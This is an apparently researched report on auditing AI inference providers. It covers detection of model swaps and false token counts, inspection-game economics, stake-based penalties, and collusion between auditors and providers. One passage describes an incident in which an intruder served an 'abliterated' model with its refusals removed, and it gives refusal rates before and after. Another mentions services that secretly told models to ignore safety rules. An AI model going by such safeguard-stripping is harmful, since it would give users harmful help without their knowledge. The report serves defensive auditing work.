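The estimate of f is the least certain number in this calculation. None of the few thousand honest answers in the experiments set off an alarm, but that by itself shows little more than that f is probably below one in a thousand. Guo and colleagues reached the lower figure by fitting a statistical curve to the most extreme honest answers and extrapolating. If the true rate were one in a thousand, an honest provider would also average three alarms a day and would fail the four-alarm rule on 35% of days.

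The rule is designed to catch large-scale fraud and does little to stop smaller frauds, because it tolerates a few alarms to protect honest providers. A provider that falsifies 0.1% of its answers instead of 10% causes only 0.03 genuine alarms a day, so it will practically never reach four. At a billion requests a day and a fifth of a cent per false answer, it earns $2,000 a day from the fraud.

To make honesty the better choice on every request, the auditor has to charge a penalty for every alarm, including false ones. With d at 1% and f at 1 in 100,000, an honest provider would lose about 0.1% of what it could have earned by lying on every request, which seems reasonable. The auditor could keep the four-alarm rule for harsher measures, such as ending a contract, where a mistake would do much more harm.

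The size of the penalty depends on the type of lie. The table combines the detection rates Guo and colleagues measured with the illustrative figures used earlier: 3,000 audits in a billion requests, and a gain of $0.002 for a swapped model or $0.0005 for a compressed copy.

| False report | Type of question | Detection probability | Penalty needed per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy of Qwen3-32B | Mathematics | 1.3% | $12,800 |
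| 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mathematics | 10.3% | $1,600 |
| Llama 3 8B in place of 70B | Mathematics | 42% | $1,600 |
| Llama 3 8B in place of 70B | General knowledge | 99% | $670 |

The provider sees each question before it chooses a model. If it substitutes the small Llama only on mathematics, a penalty based on the 99% detection rate will be less than half of what the auditor needs. The auditor therefore has to base the penalty on the lowest detection rate among the kinds of request the provider can recognise.

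### Evidence that the provider controls

A test with very low error rates in the laboratory can still fail in use if the provider supplies the evidence, because the provider knows what a passing record looks like and may be able to run the auditor's test on a report before submitting it. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that false reports can satisfy several published token audits, including the martingale test. A stricter threshold doesn't remove this weakness, because the auditor is still judging how plausible the record is rather than whether it is true.

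The paper recommends tying token counts to evidence outside the provider's control, using attested hardware, cryptographic proof or re-execution by a third party.

Attested hardware relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. The machine's owner can't alter a program running inside it, and the processor signs a statement of which program ran. A small program that only counts tokens as the model writes them would settle disputes over how visible text was split into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the counter can certify how many tokens passed through it, but not that the model produced them while working on the customer's request. Establishing that requires running the model inside the sealed environment too. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown from doing so at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. They add that only certain Nvidia hardware supports it, so a provider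 that uses Google's or Amazon's chips would have to rebuild much of its system. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

A cryptographic proof lets the auditor verify that the committed model produced the answer, without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware manufacturer. Checking a proof is quick, but existing systems for producing one are far too slow to cover every request. They also restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on current graphics cards. IMMACULATE can work with either kind of evidence, but its prototype used attested hardware, so its reported overhead doesn't indicate what the overhead of purely cryptographic proofs would be.

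Re-execution, the most direct of the three, means that someone else who has the weights runs the request again. This takes less time than producing the original answer, because a model writes one token after another but can read a finished text in a single pass. TopLoc, an earlier method that Guo and colleagues describe, uses this shortcut. The checker still has to allow for rounding. To check hidden reasoning, it also needs the full reasoning text from the provider, so that it can test whether the advertised model would plausibly have written it. The main obstacle is access to the weights. Anyone can rerun an open-weight model, but the maker of a closed one would have to entrust its weights, which are its most valuable asset, to an outside firm.

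Even a genuine count can end up in a false bill when several companies handle a request. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that passes two calls to a provider, receives two valid receipts, and then charges the customer twice for one call and leaves out the other. Every item on the bill has a valid signature, and the total adds up. The paper's protocol, TokenProv, gives each call its own identifier and requires both companies to sign when one hands the call to the other. The auditor then checks that every call the provider accepted appears on the bill exactly once. The provider keeps a copy of the signed handoff, so it can show the auditor a call that the broker omitted.

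TokenProv accepts either attested hardware or cryptographic proofs as evidence of the count. As in IMMACULATE, the provider can commit to its records immediately and produce the proof only if an auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, this cut the delay the protocol added for the customer from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. In the experiments, the auditor rejected all 1,600 dishonest queries, even though each carried valid signatures. With signed receipts, five models ran at 94% to 107% of their normal speed. But a signature shows only who made a statement, so these figures exclude the overhead of proving that the count is true. The proofs in the eight-call test also had a limited scope.

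### A swap that capability tests missed

An auditor also must decide which differences between models to look for. Many outside checks use benchmarks, standard sets of questions that measure how capable a model is. Benchmarks can miss a change in what a model is willing to do, as happened in November 2026 at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI models for customers.

According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced a copy of the DeepSeek model behind one of its services with an "abliterated" version, modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The swap lasted a little over 53 hours, from 01:24 UTC on November 8 to 06:35 on November 10. The intruder did not change the rest of the configuration, and customers whose requests reached the affected copy received answers under the original model's name.

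The company later tested the modified weights, which are publicly available. Scores on two capability benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and τ-bench (tasks that require tools), were unaffected. Refusals nearly disappeared:

| Set of harmful requests | Refusals by the original model | Refusals by the modified model |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
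| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

An auditor that compared scores on the two capability benchmarks would have had almost no chance of noticing, however many questions it asked. One request from JailbreakBench would have given a fairly reliable verdict. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever the model complies, d is 99% and f is 2%. If it sends two requests and raises an alarm only when the model complies with both, d is still 98% and f falls to about 0.04%, assuming the two results are independent.

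Such requests are hard to hide. The three sets are public, so a provider that had made the swap itself could recognise them and send them to the original model. Newly written requests would be harder to spot, but they would have to be about as rare as harmful requests are in ordinary traffic. If one request in a thousand is harmful, an auditor that makes 3,000 checks a day would send about seven harmful ones in 53 hours. Seven would very probably be enough to expose this swap if the auditor looks at refusals and most requests go to the modified copy.

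Comparing the wording of ordinary answers might also work. Zhu and colleagues tested services that secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules, and their rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on everyday conversations. But those instructions give the model a new persona, which probably affects the wording of nearly everything it writes. An abliterated model's wording may differ much less on harmless questions. Prime Intellect's notice includes no results for that comparison.

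Prime Intellect gained nothing from the false model name and, by its own account, didn't know about it. The condition for honest reporting assumes that a provider chooses whether to lie, so in this case it only gives the provider a reason to invest in security. An audit's value here depends on how soon it detects the problem. A check of refusals at a fixed time each day would have run at least twice during the swap, but a weekly check would probably have missed it.

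## What equilibria arise when audits are costly and repeated?

The condition for honest reporting treats the audit probability as fixed. But each audit costs money, and an auditor that keeps finding honest reports has a reason to audit less often. When the auditor also responds to incentives, the two sides are playing an inspection game. The theory of these games dates from the 1960s and has been applied to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the main models.

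### One request, two players

Suppose a check costs the auditor k, and the auditor gains b whenever a check exposes a false report. The gain might be a share of the penalty or a bonus from a regulator. There are no false alarms (f = 0), and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The average payoffs for a single request are:

| | Provider lies | Provider is honest |
|---|---|---|
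| Auditor checks | Provider g − dF, auditor db − k | Provider 0, auditor −k |
| Auditor doesn't check | Provider g, auditor 0 | Provider 0, auditor 0 |

If dF is larger than g and db is larger than k, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The provider is honest if the auditor always checks, but checking an honest provider wastes k, so the auditor stops. The provider then starts lying, which makes checks worthwhile again.

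In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides randomise. A player that clearly preferred one option would choose it every time, so each side's rate must leave the other indifferent. The provider is indifferent when g = pdF. If q is the probability that the provider lies, the auditor is indifferent when qdb = k. Therefore

p = g/(dF) and q = k/(db).

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives this solution for inspectors who never miss a crime. The factor d extends it to audits that sometimes fail.

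Suppose a provider gains $0.002 per lie and pays a $10 penalty for each one detected. Each audit costs the auditor $0.05 and detects a lie with probability 0.9, and the auditor earns a $5 bounty per detection. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 0.002/(0.9 × 10) ≈ 0.022% of requests, and the provider lies on 0.05/(0.9 × 5) ≈ 1.1% of them. Over a billion requests, the auditor makes about 222,000 checks and detects about 2,200 of the provider's 11 million lies. The provider gains about $22,000 from lying and pays the same amount in penalties. The auditor earns about $11,000 in bounties and spends it all on checks.

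The two formulas are odd in that the provider's gain and penalty determine how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's costs and rewards determine how often the provider lies.

| Change | Audit probability | Cheating probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022% | 1.1% |
| Penalty doubled to $20 | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| Bounty doubled to $10 | 0.022% | 0.56% |
| Audit cost halved to $0.025 | 0.022% | 0.56% |
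| Penalty and bounty both doubled | 0.011% | 0.56% |

Doubling the penalty for lying halves the audit rate, which saves the auditor money, but the provider lies just as often. If the auditor kept auditing at the old rate, the provider would stop lying altogether. The auditor would then find nothing and cut back until lying broke even again.

### Do larger penalties really make no difference?

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the same kind of game to an AI model that solves problems and another that checks its work. It cites laboratory experiments on the "paradox of penalties", in which people playing inspectors checked less when the punishment was higher, as the theory predicts, but people playing offenders responded to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. A larger penalty may therefore reduce cheating in practice, at least among people who don't calculate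 the equilibrium, though a large company has more reason to calculate it than a volunteer in a laboratory does.

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy others who did better, so a behaviour that dies out can never return. Rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium until chance eliminates one behaviour in each group. Crime usually dies out when penalties are either large or barely larger than the gain from crime. Moderate penalties carry the greatest risk that everyone becomes a criminal.

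When inspectors were extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. Crime that started below the equilibrium rate, 1.1% in the example above, then tended to take over, because inspectors gave up before criminals did. These results depend on agents only copying one another. A real auditor that has stopped checking can start again when customers complain, so auditing is unlikely to disappear permanently in a market with a few providers and one agency. The observation that rare cheating can discourage inspectors is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the details of the simulation.

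### An auditor that keeps its promise

Suppose the auditor can commit to checking 0.023% of requests, slightly more than in the equilibrium. A false report then costs the provider 0.00023 × 0.9 × $10 = $0.00207 on average and earns $0.002, so the provider does better by reporting honestly on every request. The auditor makes almost the same number of checks as before, about 230,000 per billion requests, but the provider no longer makes the 11 million false reports.

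Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result and credits the idea to Maschler (1966). An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate chooses exactly the equilibrium rate. The inspected company then obeys the rules even though it is indifferent, because the inspector could otherwise make obeying strictly better by raising the rate slightly. The inspector does better than without commitment, and the company does no worse.

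The theorem requires that the inspector prefers honesty, and a bounty can undermine that preference. Let h be the harm that a false report does to the customers the auditor works for. This harm doesn't change the mixed equilibrium, because it occurs whether or not the auditor checks. At the equilibrium audit rate, each false report earns the auditor an average bounty of pdb = gb/F, which is a tenth of a cent here. The auditor prefers honesty if h is larger than that, but an auditor that cared only about its income would prefer that the provider keep lying. If each false report costs a customer a fifth of a cent, honesty saves customers about $22,000 per billion requests, while the auditor gives up about $11,000 in bounties.

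Even an auditor that wants honesty is tempted to stop auditing once the provider reports honestly, because each check costs five cents and finds nothing. Stopping would save $11,500 per billion requests, and the provider wouldn't notice immediately because the audits are hidden. But the provider can predict this temptation, so if nothing holds the auditor to its announcement, the provider has no reason to believe it, and the two return to the mixed equilibrium.

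Hidden audits make this problem worse, because hiding which requests the auditor checks also hides whether it checks any. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides on inspections with a probability others can verify, and the public random draws described earlier can play that role. A legal duty is another option. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) assumes one when modelling truthful reports to a regulator.

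How auditors are paid also affects whether they keep checking. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which independent auditors rerun AI queries to verify the answers. In a formal dispute, the auditors share the money taken from a provider's stake, so they earn nothing from these penalties if everyone is honest. The service also has "light audits", random checks that carry no penalty, and it can pay for them out of usage fees. Paying auditors for each completed check removes the temptation to stop, but someone then has to confirm that they did the work.

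### Counting the auditor's visits

Commitment doesn't fully solve the problem if a company can see when the auditor has used up its budget. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has fewer visits than periods. One motivating example is the theft of nuclear material, where the inspector may be unable to tell whether a theft happened in an earlier period that had no visit.

Suppose an inspector can make one visit in ten days, a visit always exposes any violation committed that day, and the company wants to commit a single violation. The penalty is 100 times the gain. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector visits on the first day with probability 1/110, and this probability rises slightly each day. An inspector who hasn't visited by the last day visits then. The company obeys the rules until it has seen the visit, then commits its violation. The visit comes before the last day with probability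 9/110, so the company gets away with its violation about 8% of the time despite the penalty.

If the company couldn't see the visit, the inspector could choose one of the ten days at random. A violation on any day would then carry a 10% chance of a penalty worth 100 times the gain, so the company would never risk one. This comparison isn't in the paper, but it shows that hidden audits not only prevent a provider from behaving well only under inspection, but also prevent it from noticing that the inspections are over.

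### Years of dealing with the same companies

An auditor that can't commit to future audits may still have reasons to keep checking if it expects to deal with the same companies for years. In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) study a regulator that can't commit to future inspections and a company that is supposed to report its own breaches. In the equilibrium that is best for the regulator, it inspects on a fixed schedule. When the company admits a breach, it pays fines and the inspections pause until the breach is over. They also show that the regulator would do better if it could commit to random inspections.

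A fixed schedule can work in that setting because breaches tend to last, so a later visit may still find them. A false token count lasts only a moment, so an AI provider that knew the schedule could lie the day before an inspection and report honestly on the day. An auditor could therefore use a predictable schedule only if it examined sealed records of earlier requests.

Publicised penalties can also deter violations for some time afterwards. Dilme and Garrett (2017) explain this by the cost of starting enforcement, such as hiring specialists and coordinating staff. An agency that has just caught an offender has already paid that cost, so others have reason to expect more checks. However, *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2008) finds that an inspector who plans ahead may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

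### Planning for the worst equilibrium

At the equilibrium audit rate, von Stengel's result depends on the provider choosing honesty when it is indifferent. With several providers, there may also be more than one equilibrium, as in the earlier example where ten providers shared a single audit. Das and colleagues therefore design audit rules assuming that the agents will settle on the equilibrium worst for the auditor.

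In one model of benefit claims, an agency commits in advance to an audit probability for each category that applicants can claim. Suppose half the applicants belong in a low category that pays 1 and half in a high category that pays 2. Each audit costs the agency 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the high benefit faces a penalty of 4. If the agency audits high claims with a probability of 25%, a low applicant who claims the high benefit gets 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average, the same as from an honest claim.

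Not counting the benefit it pays, the agency values an honest low claim at 3, an honest high claim at 4, and a false claim at 0. If it audits slightly more than 25% of high claims, everyone is honest and the agency gains almost 1.88 per applicant. If it audits exactly 25%, every low applicant lies in the worst equilibrium, and the agency's gain falls to 0.25.

This example has no exact best policy, because the agency can always save a little more by moving closer to 25% but must never reach it. Das and colleagues prove that such games exist and give an algorithm that gets as close to the best possible result as the agency wants. Its running time grows with the square of the number of categories. For a provider that could name any of ten models in its report, the basic search compares 110 candidate policies.

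The best policy may still leave some applicants lying if deterring them would cost more than it saves. But the penalty paradox disappears under commitment. Das and colleagues show that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit can never leave the agency worse off. They also find that, under certain assumptions about how applicants respond, an agency that pays for each audit instead of working within a fixed budget gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the overall mix of reports. One assumption is that no single applicant can affect that mix, but in a market with five large AI providers, one company could.

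### Auditing the deletion of personal data

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested API gateways) applies an inspection game to a different duty of AI companies, deleting personal data when people demand it under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If a company has trained a model on the data, deleting the file isn't enough, because the model still reflects the data. Machine unlearning tries to remove that influence without retraining the whole model, but it usually makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly.

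The company chooses how much influence to leave behind, ε, where zero means complete removal. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m. In the main version of the model, the tests detect incomplete deletion with probability 1 − e^(−mε). Four tests have an 86% chance of detecting it if ε is 0.5, and two tests have the same chance if ε is 1.

Lin and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium, in which the auditor always does some testing and the company neither ignores deletion requests nor fully complies with them. As people ask for more data to be deleted, the company deletes less thoroughly, because compliance would do more damage to its model. If fines are high, the auditor at first responds with more tests, then runs fewer once the poor deletion becomes easy to detect. In simulations with a small model that recognises handwritten digits, testing declined once requests covered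 more than 4.5% of the training data at a fine of 20 times the cost of a test, and 3.7% at a fine of 30 times.

A higher fine improves deletion in these simulations, though with diminishing returns. This is consistent with the basic inspection game because the auditor here counts fines as revenue. Raising the fine is therefore like doubling both the penalty and the bounty in the table above, which halves cheating.

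Lin and colleagues also compare keeping the number of tests secret with announcing it in advance. Announcing it always increases the auditor's overall payoff, which combines revenue, costs and concern for compliance. In the simulations, the auditor's payoff rose by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41%. An auditor of AI providers could likewise announce its audit rate and still keep the individual audits hidden.

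Announcing the audit rate helps an auditor achieve its own goals, but it doesn't necessarily improve compliance. If the auditor values revenue enough relative to compliance, it announces fewer tests than it would have carried out in secret, and the company deletes less thoroughly. The public therefore benefits from the announcement only if the auditor has the right goals.

### A stake that shrinks

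Many services that sell AI computing through blockchains rely on deposits. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) examine three of them, including EigenAI, in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. Restaking means pledging cryptocurrency that already secures the Ethereum network as security for another service. The provider deposits a stake S, and the service checks the provider's work with probability p. In the basic model, a check always exposes a lie. The provider loses a fraction α of its remaining stake for each detected lie, so the penalty F is αS.

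The usual security argument looks at one round and requires

pαS ≥ g.

This is the familiar condition for honesty, with d = 1 and f = 0. Suppose the stake is $500, the service checks 1% of rounds and takes 20% of the remaining stake for each detected lie, and a lie earns $1. The first penalty is $100, which averages $1 per lie, so the provider breaks even. After one detected lie, the stake is $400 and the next penalty is $80. After three detected lies, the average penalty per lie is 51 cents, but a lie still earns $1. A provider that keeps lying can't lose more than its original $500, and after 1,000 rounds its lies have earned $1,000.

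To correct the condition, let w be the probability that the provider is still in business in the next round. A provider that always lies can expect a total gain of g/(1 − w). Its average penalty starts at pαS and shrinks by a factor of 1 − pα each round, so the penalties add up to pαS/(1 − w(1 − pα)). For the penalties to be at least as large as the gain, the service needs

pαS ≥ g(1 + wpα/(1 − w)).

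With w = 0.95 and the figures above, the extra factor makes the required stake 3.8% larger. The longer the provider expects to stay, the larger the stake has to be. Shang and colleagues calculate the following requirements for a provider that saves a quarter of its reward by cheating, with one round per day. The one-round condition would require a stake of 125 times the reward.

| Probability of staying another day | Expected time in business | Stake needed, in rewards per round | Stake needed under the proposed rules |
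|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 days | 129.8 | 120.4 |
| 0.98 | 50 days | 137.3 | 114.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 149.8 | 106.7 |
| 0.995 | 200 days | 174.8 | 99.8 |

The proposed rules check a provider more often after suspicious behaviour and take a larger share of the stake from one with a bad record. They also keep the stake at risk for 200 rounds after the provider asks to withdraw it, so it can't cheat and leave immediately. Shang and colleagues prove that these rules deter cheating at a constant rate, if that rate is above a chosen minimum and the provider is patient enough. It's still an open question whether the proof extends to every strategy that changes over time. In simulations with a basic penalty of 20% of the stake, the most profitable constant rate of cheating still raised profits by about 3%, but a 30% penalty removed that gain.

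The theorem about shrinking stakes is sound, but some of the estimates for real services don't fit the formulas. Shang and colleagues report that cheating would raise profits by 5.4% to 8.2% at EigenAI and by 1.5% to 2.5% at the least affected service. With the stated audit and penalty rates for EigenAI, and cheating that saves 15% to 40% of the reward, their formula gives only about 0.5% to 1.5%. They also use values of w from 0.92 to 0.98, although the daily exit rates they cite imply 0.985 to 0.995. This error works in the other direction, because at the higher values an EigenAI-like service would need a stake 13% to 40% above the one-round requirement, instead of 2% to 10%.

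A shrinking stake is also a problem for honest providers. Suppose a provider has deposited 129.8 times its reward, and a false alarm takes 20% of that. The remaining stake, about 104 times the reward, is less than even the one-round condition requires, so cheating becomes the provider's best choice. Topping up the stake after each penalty, as suggested earlier, avoids this as long as the provider can't serve more requests until it has paid.

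### When future profit supports honesty

Repetition has the opposite effect when a provider caught lying is removed from the service. Shang and colleagues show that the one-round condition is enough if the provider also loses its whole stake, because removal means losing all future profit.

The value of that future profit can be added to the penalty. Let R be an honest provider's profit per round, G the extra gain from a round of cheating, and Q the chance that the auditor catches the cheating in that round. A provider that cheats until it is caught, pays F and then has to leave can expect (R + G − QF)/(1 − w(1 − Q)). An honest provider can expect R/(1 − w). Honesty is at least as good when

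G ≤ Q(F + wR/(1 − w)).

The last term is the expected future profit. Consider a reseller that handles a million requests a day and earns an honest profit of $500 a day, but could gain another $2,000 a day by lying on every request. The auditor checks three requests a day on average and detects 90% of lies, so it has about a 93% chance of catching this reseller within a day if it lies. Even if losing its future profit is the only penalty, the reseller will be honest if that profit is worth at least $2,144, or a little over four days of honest profit. If the reseller has a 99.5% chance of staying open each day, its future profit is worth almost $100,000.

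This works only if the provider has future profit to lose. A reseller that makes no profit when it is honest has R = 0, so the threat of closure adds nothing. The threat also adds nothing if the reseller was about to leave anyway, or can reopen tomorrow under another name at no cost.

Expulsion also requires an accurate test. If each audit has a 3% false-alarm rate, an honest reseller audited three times a day would have about a 9% chance of being expelled each day. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, taking a provider's entire stake made every strategic form of cheating a heavy loss, but each false alarm also wiped out an honest provider's stake. They give this as one reason real services take only part of the stake.

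When customers punish cheating by leaving, repeated play can have several equilibria, even with the same audits and technology. If customers expect other providers to be honest, they leave one that is caught cheating, and the fear of losing them keeps each provider honest. If they expect every provider to cheat, they gain nothing by switching, so a provider that is caught keeps its customers and has no reason to stop cheating.

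## How can collusion weaken the audits?

An auditor can collude with the provider as well as stop working. Someone on the audit team can tell the provider which requests are audits before it answers, so that it reports honestly on those and lies on the rest. An auditor can also file a clean result after an audit has exposed a lie.

Both a changed verdict and a leak let the provider escape the penalty. Anyone who examines the same answer again can discover a changed verdict, because it contradicts the evidence. But a leak leaves no sign in the records, because the provider answered every leaked audit honestly.

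A provider can also pay an auditor not to monitor it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to misreport what monitoring found. An auditor that sends no requests protects the provider as much as one that leaks every request to it, but missing audits are easier to notice if a public random draw sets how many there should be.

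### What a leak is worth

Suppose the auditor plans pN audits among N requests, and an insider discloses a share τ of them. The provider answers those honestly. Of the remaining requests, p(1 − τ)N are audits, so the chance that any one of them is an audit is p(1 − τ)/(1 − pτ). When audits are rare, this is almost exactly p(1 − τ). With no false alarms, deterring lies on those requests takes a penalty of about

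F ≥ g/(p(1 − τ)d),

which is 1/(1 − τ) times the original. The effect is the same as when a provider recognises audits by itself, except that a leaked list never flags an ordinary customer by mistake, so the provider doesn't have to give up any of its fraud.

In the example with 3,000 audits in a billion requests, the required penalty rises from $741 to about $1,480 if half the audits leak and to about $7,400 if 90% leak. No penalty is large enough if the whole list leaks.

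If the penalty stays at $741, the list of 3,000 audits is also worth about $2 million to the provider, as much as it could earn by lying on a billion requests. Each leaked audit saves the provider 0.9 × $741 ≈ $667, the average penalty for lying on it. A junior employee who can copy the list could ask for many years' salary for it.

If the auditor selects requests only after the provider has answered them, no one can leak the list of audited requests to the provider beforehand. Covert purchases still depend on secret accounts and prompts, and one leaked account can expose every audit the auditor later sends from it.

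### The price of a clean verdict

The economic theory of bought verdicts goes back to *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal article 1986). In the paper, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor tests a sample and reports how many faults it contains.

If an employer can see every payment, a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report from a supervisor, who gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do best by reporting few faults and sharing the worker's extra pay. In the extreme case where the employer sees only that the parts have arrived, the report is worthless because no salary can make the supervisor report honestly. Tirole expects most of these hidden rewards to be something other than money. An auditor, for example, might be offered a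 job or next year's contract.

The employer can do better if it observes something else that depends on the true quality, because it can tie the supervisor's pay to that. Kofman and Lawarrée's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) studies a firm whose internal auditor may collude with the manager. The firm can also call in an external auditor, who is honest but costs more, and doing so occasionally can keep the internal auditor honest.

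The corresponding condition for AI audits is simple to derive. Suppose the auditor has found a false report that will cost the provider F. The provider will pay anything up to F to make the finding disappear. Let b be the auditor's reward for an honest finding, v the chance that a later check exposes a false clean result, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Hiding the finding then costs the auditor b + vL on average, and no bribe can satisfy both sides if

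b + vL ≥ F.

With a penalty F of $741, a bounty of $5 and a probability v of 20% that there is a later check, L must be at least $3,680. If the provider must also pay the original penalty after the check, silence is worth only (1 − v)F to the provider, and L needs to be only about $2,940.

Raising F alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose nobody checks the auditor's work, so it loses only the $5 bounty by hiding a finding, and the two sides agree on a bribe halfway between $5 and $741. The provider then pays $373 instead of the $741 penalty, and lying is profitable again. If the auditor settles for $6, the lie costs the provider $6 whether the official penalty is $741 or $74,000. A large stake doesn't help either, because the provider loses it only if the auditor reports the lie. The basic model by Shang and colleagues assumes an honest verifier, so it doesn't address this problem.

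An auditor that kept the whole penalty (b = F) would have no reason to take a bribe. But it would have a strong reason to invent violations, or to threaten an honest provider with an invented one, and the provider would pay up to F to avoid that too. Large rewards are safe only if someone else can verify the evidence behind each finding.

### More auditors, more leaks

Using several auditors makes it harder for a provider to buy a verdict, but it also makes the list of audits more likely to leak. Suppose three auditors all see the same list, and each is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that all three are corrupt is only 0.1%, but one corrupt auditor is enough to leak the list, so it leaks with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

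| Auditors | All corrupt | Majority corrupt | Shared list leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.86% | 41.0% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.27% | 52.2% |

The three auditors can avoid this problem because they need secrecy only until the provider has answered and reported, and they don't have to work together before then. Each can send its own 1,000 requests from its own accounts without telling the others. Once the provider has committed to its reports, the auditors share their evidence and all three judge it.

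If three auditors split the audits equally, a corrupt auditor can leak only its own third. If one auditor leaks, the necessary penalty rises by half, to $1,111. If two leak, it rises to three times its original level, or $2,222. A penalty of $1,111 is high enough if at most one auditor leaks, which has a probability of 97.2%. A penalty of $2,222 is high enough unless all three leak, so it suffices with 99.9% probability.

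Separate lists also help reveal leaks. If the provider lies on a tenth of ordinary requests and an audit detects 90% of lies, each auditor should find about 90 lies in 1,000 audits. An auditor that finds none has leaked its list, hidden its findings or used accounts that the provider recognised. Comparing auditors' results is much less useful against small frauds, because if the provider lies on only 0.1% of requests, an honest auditor finds nothing about 41% of the time.

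These figures assume that the auditors become corrupt independently. That assumption may fail if the same provider approaches all of them or if they all depend on the same cloud company for business. In the worst case, where the three are always corrupt together, the chance of a bought verdict goes back up to 10%.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a committee of auditors to vet skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load. Auditors deposit a stake and vote, and those with better reputations have more weight. They lose money if they vote against the consensus or if later evidence overturns their vote. The paper reports stable accuracy with 20% to 40% of the auditors colluding, but it assumes that honest auditors hold a majority of the weighted votes. If colluders outvoted them, honest auditors would lose money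 for voting correctly.

### Auditors who check one another

*Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) studies Shelby, a network of companies that store pieces of customers' files and audit one another. No majority vote can impose a fine in this network. A company earns a small reward each time it reports that another has passed an audit.

Crystal and colleagues prove that these peer audits fail completely if nobody checks them. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, no company stores its data or carries out its audits, and every company reports that all the others passed.

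Shelby deters false passes by inspecting about one reported pass in 5,000. An auditor that reports a pass must keep the cryptographic proof it received from the other company, and it pays a penalty of about $1,000 if it can't produce that proof when inspected. A false pass therefore costs the auditor 20 cents on average, which is 400,000 times the $0.0000005 reward for reporting a pass. With penalties and rewards in this range, honest storage and honest auditing are the only equilibrium.

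The result also covers groups of fewer than half the companies. Even if the members can bind themselves to a joint plan, they do best by storing their data, because outsiders hold a majority in every audit. They can save only the cost of auditing one another. At the paper's estimate of $0.0000001 per audit, a group of 100 would save about a tenth of a cent per round. Crystal and colleagues suggest removing this gain by making auditors commit to the proofs when they file their reports, so that a colluding company can't supply a missing proof later.

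Goren works on Shelby, and the calibration uses figures from its engineers, which is one reason for caution. A larger one is that AI audits are harder to inspect, because a storage proof is either valid or not, whereas a test of which model answered can be wrong. The bribes are also bigger. At Shelby's inspection rate, a $741 bribe would require a sanction of $3.7 million for each hidden finding to offset it. An AI auditor would need to be inspected much more often, or the penalty for providers would need to be much lower than $741.

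### When providers cooperate

Providers can also help one another by sharing which accounts they have identified as the auditor's. Suppose an auditor uses the same accounts to check five providers, and each provider has a 20% chance of identifying any given account. If they don't share what they know, each one escapes a fifth of its audits, and the necessary penalty rises from $741 to $926. If they do, an account stays hidden only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, and the penalty must rise to about $2,260.

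Providers that pool information about the prompts they receive could spot audits that none of them would recognise alone. An auditor comparing providers has to ask them the same questions, so the same unusual prompt may reach all five in one week. The providers could notice this by comparing digests of the prompts, without exchanging customers' text. Some real customers also test several models with one prompt, but a provider would lose little by answering those honestly too.

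The auditor can defend itself by using different accounts, payment cards and prompts for each provider. It can still compare how often providers lie, though it can no longer compare their answers to identical questions.

Providers have legitimate reasons to share some information, such as lists of accounts suspected of fraud, and these lists could easily include an auditor's account. But a provider that warns a rival saves the rival money, so it needs to expect something in return. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that collusion is easier when a few firms deal with one another repeatedly and can observe one another's behaviour. Competition authorities sometimes respond by restricting what firms publish. In a container-shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing price increases they might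 not carry out, because rivals could use the announcements to coordinate. An audit agency could similarly limit the sharing of account lists or route it through an independent body.

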